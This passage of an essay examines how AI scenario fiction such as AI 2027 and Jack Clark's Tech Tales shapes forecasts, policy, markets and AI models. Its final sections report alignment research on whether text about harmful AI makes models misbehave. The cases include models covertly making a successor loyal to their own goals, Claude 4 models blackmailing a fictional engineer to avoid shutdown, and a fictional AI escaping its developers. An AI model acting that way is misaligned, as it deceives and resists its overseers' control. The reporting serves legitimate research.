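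The takeover is also more likely than the story about it, since it can happen without an attack. With longer stories the gap can be much wider. Suppose the ten-step story has an 11% chance, and five other stories reach the same ending with a 10% chance each. If no two of these six stories can both happen, the ending has a 61% chance. So a critic who multiplies out the steps of *AI 2027* and gets a tiny number has shown that events are unlikely to go exactly that way, which *AI 2027* would readily accept, but has shown very little about whether AI systems will escape human control.

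Tversky and Kahneman described a related bias. People who judge by imagining scenarios overrate an outcome that follows from one chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, relative to an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A story about AI usually follows one chain of events, so this bias could make readers underrate dangers that nobody has written a story about.

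### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics. In his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he compared "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, with "foxes", who draw on many ideas and tolerate uncertainty. The foxes generally forecast better, but one chapter describes an exception.

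Imagining scenarios can make people's probabilities less consistent, although consultants sell scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence. Tetlock asked experts to imagine various ways Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. According to a summary on Econlib (2006), their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should when the outcomes cover every possibility and can't overlap. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had pictured Quebec leaving, then Alberta drawing closer to the United States, and raised the probability of each new path without lowering the others enough.

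The foxes were worse at this than the hedgehogs, as Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) also noted in their review of the book. Foxes who specialised in the country concerned were worst of all. LeCompte adds in his review that the effect grew with the amount of detail and was larger for stories of change than for stories of continuity. The hedgehogs dismissed futures that didn't fit their theories, a habit that usually hurt their forecasts but protected them here. When Tetlock confronted the experts with their faulty sums, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes tended to move towards the ones they had formed during the exercise.

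Probabilities that add up to 158% are a mistake whatever happens to Canada. It is harder to say whether the exercises also made the forecasts less accurate. The experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened, and Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the foxes' accuracy scores fell while the hedgehogs' stayed the same. But LeCompte describes this evidence as limited, and Canada and Japan each had only one outcome, so luck matters a lot. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by little more than one percentage point. If a few more had voted the other way, the foxes who took a break-up seriously might have looked wise.

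Even so, the result should worry anyone who reads a lot of AI scenarios. In Tetlock's exercises, well-informed, open-minded people were the most easily misled, and they are probably also the keenest readers of these scenarios.

### Getting lost in a story

Tetlock's experts knew they were doing an exercise in judgement. Someone reading a story for pleasure has less reason to be on guard. Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) tested whether it changes beliefs.

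Green and Brock's main text, "Murder at the Mall", is a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. Readers answered 15 questions about how absorbed they had been, such as whether they could picture the events and whether their minds had wandered. More absorbed readers held beliefs that agreed more with the story, liked its protagonists more and noticed fewer false notes in it. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

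People who already feared psychiatric patients might have found the story more gripping, which would explain part of the correlation. But in the last of the four experiments, with 258 participants, Green and Brock used reading instructions to change how absorbed people became, and less absorbed readers took on fewer of the story's beliefs. Appel and Richter (2010), in *Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion*, cite other studies in which fiction changed beliefs even about matters incidental to the plot, and these changes seem to last.

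Green and Brock think this happens partly because absorbed readers argue back less, and partly because a story can feel like direct experience. A story can persuade people of something true in the same way. But a story can be absorbing even when its events are unusual. The murder in the shopping centre really happened, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous psychiatric patients usually are.

"As I Lay Dreaming" looks the most likely of Clark's stories to have this effect, because it has a dying child, a father to sympathise with and a long wait to find out what happens. The early story about the automated factory is probably much less likely to have it, because it has no characters.

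### The case for stories

When historical evidence exists, it is better than invented evidence. But the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn worked on a kind of war that nobody had ever fought, and he valued scenarios because they could provide "ersatz experience", a phrase that Axios quotes in *A new science of prediction* (2020). Kahn wanted to deliberately create something close to what Yudkowsky warns against. That is a reasonable aim, because a planner who refuses to consider invented wars will probably fall back on memories of wars fought with other weapons.

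People also seem to explain an event more fully when they treat it as certain. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington studied "prospective hindsight", which means imagining that a future event has already happened and then explaining why. Clark does much the same when he writes a memoir from 2033. Participants gave longer explanations, with a larger share of concrete events, when they took the outcome as certain. Placing the event in the past made little difference by itself.

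The researchers in this study looked at how long people's explanations were and what kinds of reasons they gave, but did not test whether the reasons were correct. The study therefore doesn't show that the technique makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, though management writers often cite it for that claim. The technique gives people more to think about, which is useful when a group is stuck on one idea of the future. Tetlock's results suggest that it could also leave them too confident that the event they have just explained will happen.

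The best evidence that scenarios can improve forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment within it. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 people to about 45 minutes of scenario training or probability training, or to no training. The participants then spent months forecasting events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

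The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

Forecasters with scenario training did better than those with no training, and those with probability training did best, though the differences were modest. Among people working alone, forecasts from the first week of a question scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training (lower is better). But among teams in the last week of a question, scenario-trained forecasters did slightly worse than untrained ones, at 0.24 against 0.22.

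The content of the training is the most likely reason scenarios helped here when they had hurt Tetlock's experts. Mellers and colleagues taught people to come up with more futures, but also warned them against predicting too much change, telling incoherent stories and letting the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100%. The probabilities given by Tetlock's foxes had added up to far more than that. Because the team tested the training as a package, we can't tell whether imagining more futures helped at all or whether the improvement came entirely from the warnings.

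The experiment also measured forecasts, not decisions. A hospital that has rehearsed a power cut may cope better with one without being any better at predicting it. Stories might well help in the same way, even if they don't make forecasts more accurate.

### Finding possibilities and weighing them

Defenders of scenarios can accept most of the criticism and still reply that stories are for finding possibilities, and that people should estimate the probabilities separately. Tversky and Kahneman largely agreed. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but "highly misleading" as the main way to judge its probability.

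This seems right to me as a division of labour, but it is harder to carry out than it sounds.

Tetlock's experts gave their new probabilities after they had finished imagining, but the imagining still raised their estimates. Many scenario planners avoid this problem by refusing to give probabilities. According to Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, these planners think there are so many possible futures that one can only call them plausible. But a plausible disaster might have a 1% or a 40% chance of happening, and a government deciding how much to spend on preventing it needs to know roughly which.

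*A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) presents Peter Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal for combining the two approaches. They would use each scenario to produce groups of testable questions, which forecasters would answer with probabilities. *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Mechanical Dolphin's interview with Scoblic, calls these groups "question clusters". For Clark's story about the explainers, the questions might include whether any government will require human explanations of AI discoveries by 2028, or whether mathematicians will be taking longer to check AI-written proofs by then. The answers would show whether the world is moving towards the story, though not whether it will come true. Forecasters could answer the questions without reading the story, which would keep its vividness from affecting their probabilities.

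### Which safeguards work?

Short training in probability has the best evidence behind it. Mellers and colleagues taught people to ask how often similar things had happened before and to average several estimates, and the benefit appeared again in the tournament's second year. An even simpler method is to check that the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to 100%, which directly catches the error in Tetlock's exercises. But an expert can scale probabilities that total 158% down to 100% and still give too large a share to the future that was most exciting to imagine.

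The evidence is mixed on whether reading several contrasting stories protects a reader's judgement. It may stop a reader from thinking that one ending is inevitable. But when Tetlock's experts considered several futures, they judged all of them too likely. The two endings of *AI 2027* could have the same effect on a reader who never asks how likely it is that neither happens.

Judging by Green and Brock's results, calling a story fiction seems to do little to reduce its influence on readers' beliefs. Being less absorbed in the story does reduce it, so readers would plausibly benefit from stopping halfway through to question the plot, though Green and Brock didn't test exactly this.

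It may also help to think in numbers of cases. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that errors such as the conjunction fallacy can disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. But the wording matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% still gave the combination the higher figure. For a story about AI, a reader could imagine 100 futures that start from today and ask how many contain every event in the plot. Nobody can count those futures, so this can catch contradictions but can't measure anything.

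Naming a story's sources, as Clark does in his closing notes, is a plausible but unproven safeguard. The notes tell readers more than a label does, because they show which parts of the story draw on research. But like the links in Gwern's story, they could also make the invented parts seem more probable. An easy test would be to give the same Tech Tale to two groups of readers, one with the note and one without, and ask both how likely the events are.

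## Can stories about AI change what happens?

A story that predicts the future poorly can still affect it if people act differently after reading it. Writers have claimed that stories have influenced politicians, AI developers, stock markets and AI models. The evidence is strongest for AI models, because researchers can train two that differ only in their training text. They can't run a similar experiment to measure how a particular film affected the 1980s.

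### Presidents at the cinema

On 4 June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military supercomputer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Fred Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar. At a White House meeting a few days later, Reagan recounted the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

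The viewing, the question and the directive are all on record, but the link from the film to the directive is an inference. It is quite a good one, because Kaplan follows the memos and working groups from one to the other. But experts had known about the danger for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned about it in 1967, and the screenwriters consulted him. Young hackers from Milwaukee made the news in the summer of 1983 by breaking into computers at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. So the subject would probably have reached the White House anyway, and the film brought it there sooner. The film didn't guarantee a good policy, either. The directive gave the National Security Agency so much power over civilian computers that Congress took much of it back in 1987.

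Other cases are weaker. In 2023 Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, a few months before he signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, told the Associated Press that it had given Biden more to worry about. But Biden's staff were already working on AI policy, so the film can't have started the effort. Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary during the Covid pandemic, said the film *Contagion* had helped persuade him to order enough vaccine for every adult. But this is his own account of a decision that turned out well, and politicians are more willing to explain such decisions.

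In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The same worry drives the company in the scenario's "race" ending, where nearly everyone dies. Readers can take that ending as a warning against racing or as a reminder that there is a race to win. Nobody has publicly traced a law or an executive order to the scenario.

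### What the builders read

People who build AI tend to know science fiction well, but three critics complained in the second half of 2026 about how the industry uses it. The historian Jill Lepore thinks the industry's leaders misunderstand the stories. Ed Finn, who helped create Future Tense Fiction, thinks they use the stories to make their own plans look inevitable. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made his complaint when another writer asked how to avoid adding to the hype.

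Lepore made her case in Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction* (2026), an interview about her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*. She borrows an argument from Chiang's earlier essays. In the usual robot story, a machine pursues one goal and destroys whatever gets in its way. Chiang argued that modern corporations already behave this way. On this reading, an executive who fears the robot has not noticed that his own company resembles it. Lepore adds that the industry's leaders prefer Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov to Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin or Chiang.

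Lepore supports this mostly with cases, and her best is Elon Musk. Musk has named *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* as the book that influenced him most, and Lepore reads it as an attack on imperialism and the very rich. The reviewer in Business Standard (2026) wondered whether Musk had misread the book or simply didn't care, and doubted that better reading would save anyone. That doubt seems fair, since Musk also named SpaceX's landing ships after spaceships in the novels of Iain M. Banks, a socialist, and the novels don't seem to have moved his politics in that direction.

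Lepore's other question is how the robots in these stories got so much power and who gave it to them. This one is harder for Clark to avoid, because "As I Lay Dreaming" leaves open who controls the overminds.

In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026) disputes the idea that AI is coming whatever anyone does. He writes that advocates of this idea call the technology incredibly dangerous but also insist that they must be the ones to build it, as fast as possible. He argues that what looks inevitable is the result of human choices and lasts only while enough people keep imagining it. He also finds it odd that OpenAI's Sam Altman invoked *Her*, a film about a lonely man who falls in love with his operating system, when introducing a new version of ChatGPT.

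The recent Tech Tales fit Finn's description, since very capable AI arrives in all of them. It is less clear that the stories do much to cause the race. Finn's subtitle is a joke that the singularity is near but the IPO is nearer, and if money explains the race, companies might run it just as fast without science fiction. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, he also called science fiction one of the best tools for getting people to talk about technology policy.

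Chiang spoke to the novelist Charlie Jane Anders for her newsletter piece *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026). Anders worried that any story about a machine with feelings now helps technology companies suggest that they are about to build one. Chiang replied that no writer can guarantee a correct reading, and that "you cannot adjust for readers who are arbitrarily bad at reading." He said a writer can lower the risk by setting the story in the distant future or an invented world, by explaining that its machines are not language models, or by making the AI useless. Clark usually does the opposite, setting his stories a few years ahead and printing them under reports on real models.

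If Chiang is right, authors can't rely on readers to heed a warning either, though some do. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic bombs, and regarded it as just fiction. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as a fantasy, which provoked Szilard into working out how a nuclear chain reaction could release it. Szilard assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and later explained that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. He understood the book about as well as an author could hope, but he still helped build the first reactor and pressed for an American bomb.

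Several AI safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* with helping to draw them into the field. Their accounts are better evidence of how they remember their lives than of the book's effect on their careers, because someone who enjoys hundreds of thousands of words about errors in reasoning might have entered the field anyway.

### A memo from 2028

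The clearest recent claim that a story affected events comes from Wall Street. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, an investment research firm with a popular Substack newsletter, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Citrini and the investor Alap Shah wrote it as if looking back from June 2028, a device Clark also uses in his fictional memoirs.

In the story, AI agents get good enough to replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. The people who lose their jobs spend less, so companies cut costs by using more AI, and more people lose their jobs. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) reports that by the end of June 2028 in the story, unemployment has reached 10.2%, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 high, and the mortgage market is in danger.

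The next day the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points, or less than 2%, and only 27% of stocks rose. Every stock Citrini had mentioned fell by several percent, according to Oninvest. The market columnist DePorre (2026) called the report the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that the week's dip may have been the first caused in part by a self-published work of fiction.

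Why the shares fell is a matter of judgement, but Bloomberg's explanation is easier to defend. Investors were nervous before Citrini published its report, and had already sold shares in several industries that AI seemed to threaten. Earlier that month, in an essay that Fortune (2026) said had 85 million views, the AI executive Matt Shumer had compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached most Americans. The stocks in the report did worse than the index, but Citrini had chosen them because AI looked likely to hurt them. They would probably have done badly on any day when traders were worrying about AI. A fairer test would compare them with similar companies that Citrini left out.

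Even so, a story can easily affect markets, because traders who don't believe it still have reason to sell if they expect others to. Citrini had stated clearly that the piece was a thought experiment, not a forecast, but this did little to calm anyone.

Within days the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the firm thought the real crisis was ignorance of basic macroeconomics. The usual economic objection to a story like Citrini's is that the money a company saves on wages goes into lower prices, which leave customers with more to spend, or into profits, which shareholders spend or invest. For demand to collapse, a great deal of that money would have to sit idle. This is a good argument against a permanent slump but a weaker one against some very bad years. In early nineteenth-century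 Britain, for example, output per worker grew for decades while wages barely rose, a period economists call Engels' pause.

### Stories as training data

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that AI models trained on text about harmful AI become more likely to behave that way. The researcher Alex Turner popularised the term in a 2025 essay. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Anthropic explains in its account of the "persona selection model" that to predict a novel well, a model has to simulate the characters, including science-fiction robots. Developers then train it further to play one character, a helpful assistant. If the AIs in the documents mostly scheme against their makers, a model told to act as an AI may behave like them, especially in situations that the later training didn't cover. Gwern's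 story about Clippy works on the same principle.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models far smaller than the leading commercial systems, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. They trained one model on ordinary web text and a second on web text with most discussion of AI removed, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000. They trained others on ordinary text plus machine-written documents in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly or well. In the main experiments, these documents made up about 1% of the text and included news articles, research papers, science-fiction passages and film plots.

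The team then gave the models 4,174 dilemmas, each with one good and one bad option. In one, taken from *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas, and the team left the rest uncovered to see whether any effect would spread to them.

| Training text | Bad choices, matching dilemmas | Bad choices, held-back dilemmas | Matching dilemmas after assistant training |
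|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column gives results when the team also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

The good documents had a large and lasting effect. The effect of the bad ones was much less consistent. A model that guessed at random would choose badly half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% took the model from slightly better than guessing to about the same as guessing, and the rise did not appear on the held-back dilemmas. After assistant training, the model with bad AIs throughout its text did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The bad documents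 did clear and lasting harm only when they came at the very end. The experiment therefore supports the idea that text about AI shapes how models behave, but gives weaker support to the fear that gloomy writing on the internet makes them dangerous.

Multiple-choice questions are also a crude measure of what a model would do with real tools and a long task. The team couldn't afford to repeat each training run, and its assistant training was simpler than what the big companies use.

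Tice and colleagues also tried fiction by itself. They rewrote out-of-copyright books, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and dependable AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. One possible reason is that most of the words in a story describe scenery, plot and other characters. Another is that the documents about dilemmas closely resembled the test.

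Anthropic has had better results with stories. In earlier tests, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the safety training had left a gap, which the models filled with expectations about AI from their original training text, most likely from science fiction. This differs from the explanation Lepore takes from Chiang, that machines would be ruthless because ruthless companies program them.

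The researchers' evidence for the science-fiction part is indirect, because nobody removed the science fiction from Claude's training text to see what would happen. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had switched from its trained character to a stock one.

The team did add fiction, though, by having a model write stories in which an AI acts in line with the constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave. About 12,000 of the stories also described the AI's inner life, such as how it sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. None was specifically about blackmail. Adding these stories to the other training documents cut bad behaviour in the tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In the best-known result, constitution documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, so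 the drop can't be credited to the stories alone.

Several differences could explain why stories worked here and not for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic used much more capable models and wrote stories that explain why the AI acts as it does, while in the rewritten classics the AI was often a minor character. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind, ethical AI might work. Stories may not be the most efficient method. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas also reduced bad behaviour sharply. The researchers, who work for the company that sells the model, warn that their tests can't rule out harmful actions in situations they haven't thought of.

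Neither team tested short stories that people post online. The nearest evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who removed most AI discussion from one model's training text and found that it behaved somewhat better than the ordinary model. But they removed news, research and fiction together, about 9% of the main training text, so the result can't show how much the fiction contributed. For now, developers also have far more influence over how a model behaves than any author does, because they can outweigh what is on the internet by adding their own documents late in training, as Anthropic does.

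### Have the Tech Tales had an effect?

Nobody has published a measurement of what the Tech Tales do to readers, policy, markets or AI models.

Clark's stories seem unlikely to affect models through quantity alone. He has written fewer than 500, which even at 1,000 words each would come to less than half a million words. Tice and colleagues added roughly 8,000 times as much text to models much smaller than Claude, and they leave open whether larger models would need more.

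It also isn't clear whether the stories would make models behave better or worse. Digital Cornbread is generous and likeable, but its escape from its developers would count as bad behaviour in Tice and colleagues' test. A model trained on many such stories might learn that a good AI runs away. A writer worried about this could still write about dangerous subjects, because in many of the documents that worked best, the AI considers the bad option and rejects it.

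The effect on people could be larger, because Clark has many readers and a senior job at an AI company. If writing about the explainers changed his view of how much of AI's work people need to understand, that could matter more than the story's effect on other readers, though even he might not know whether writing it changed his view.
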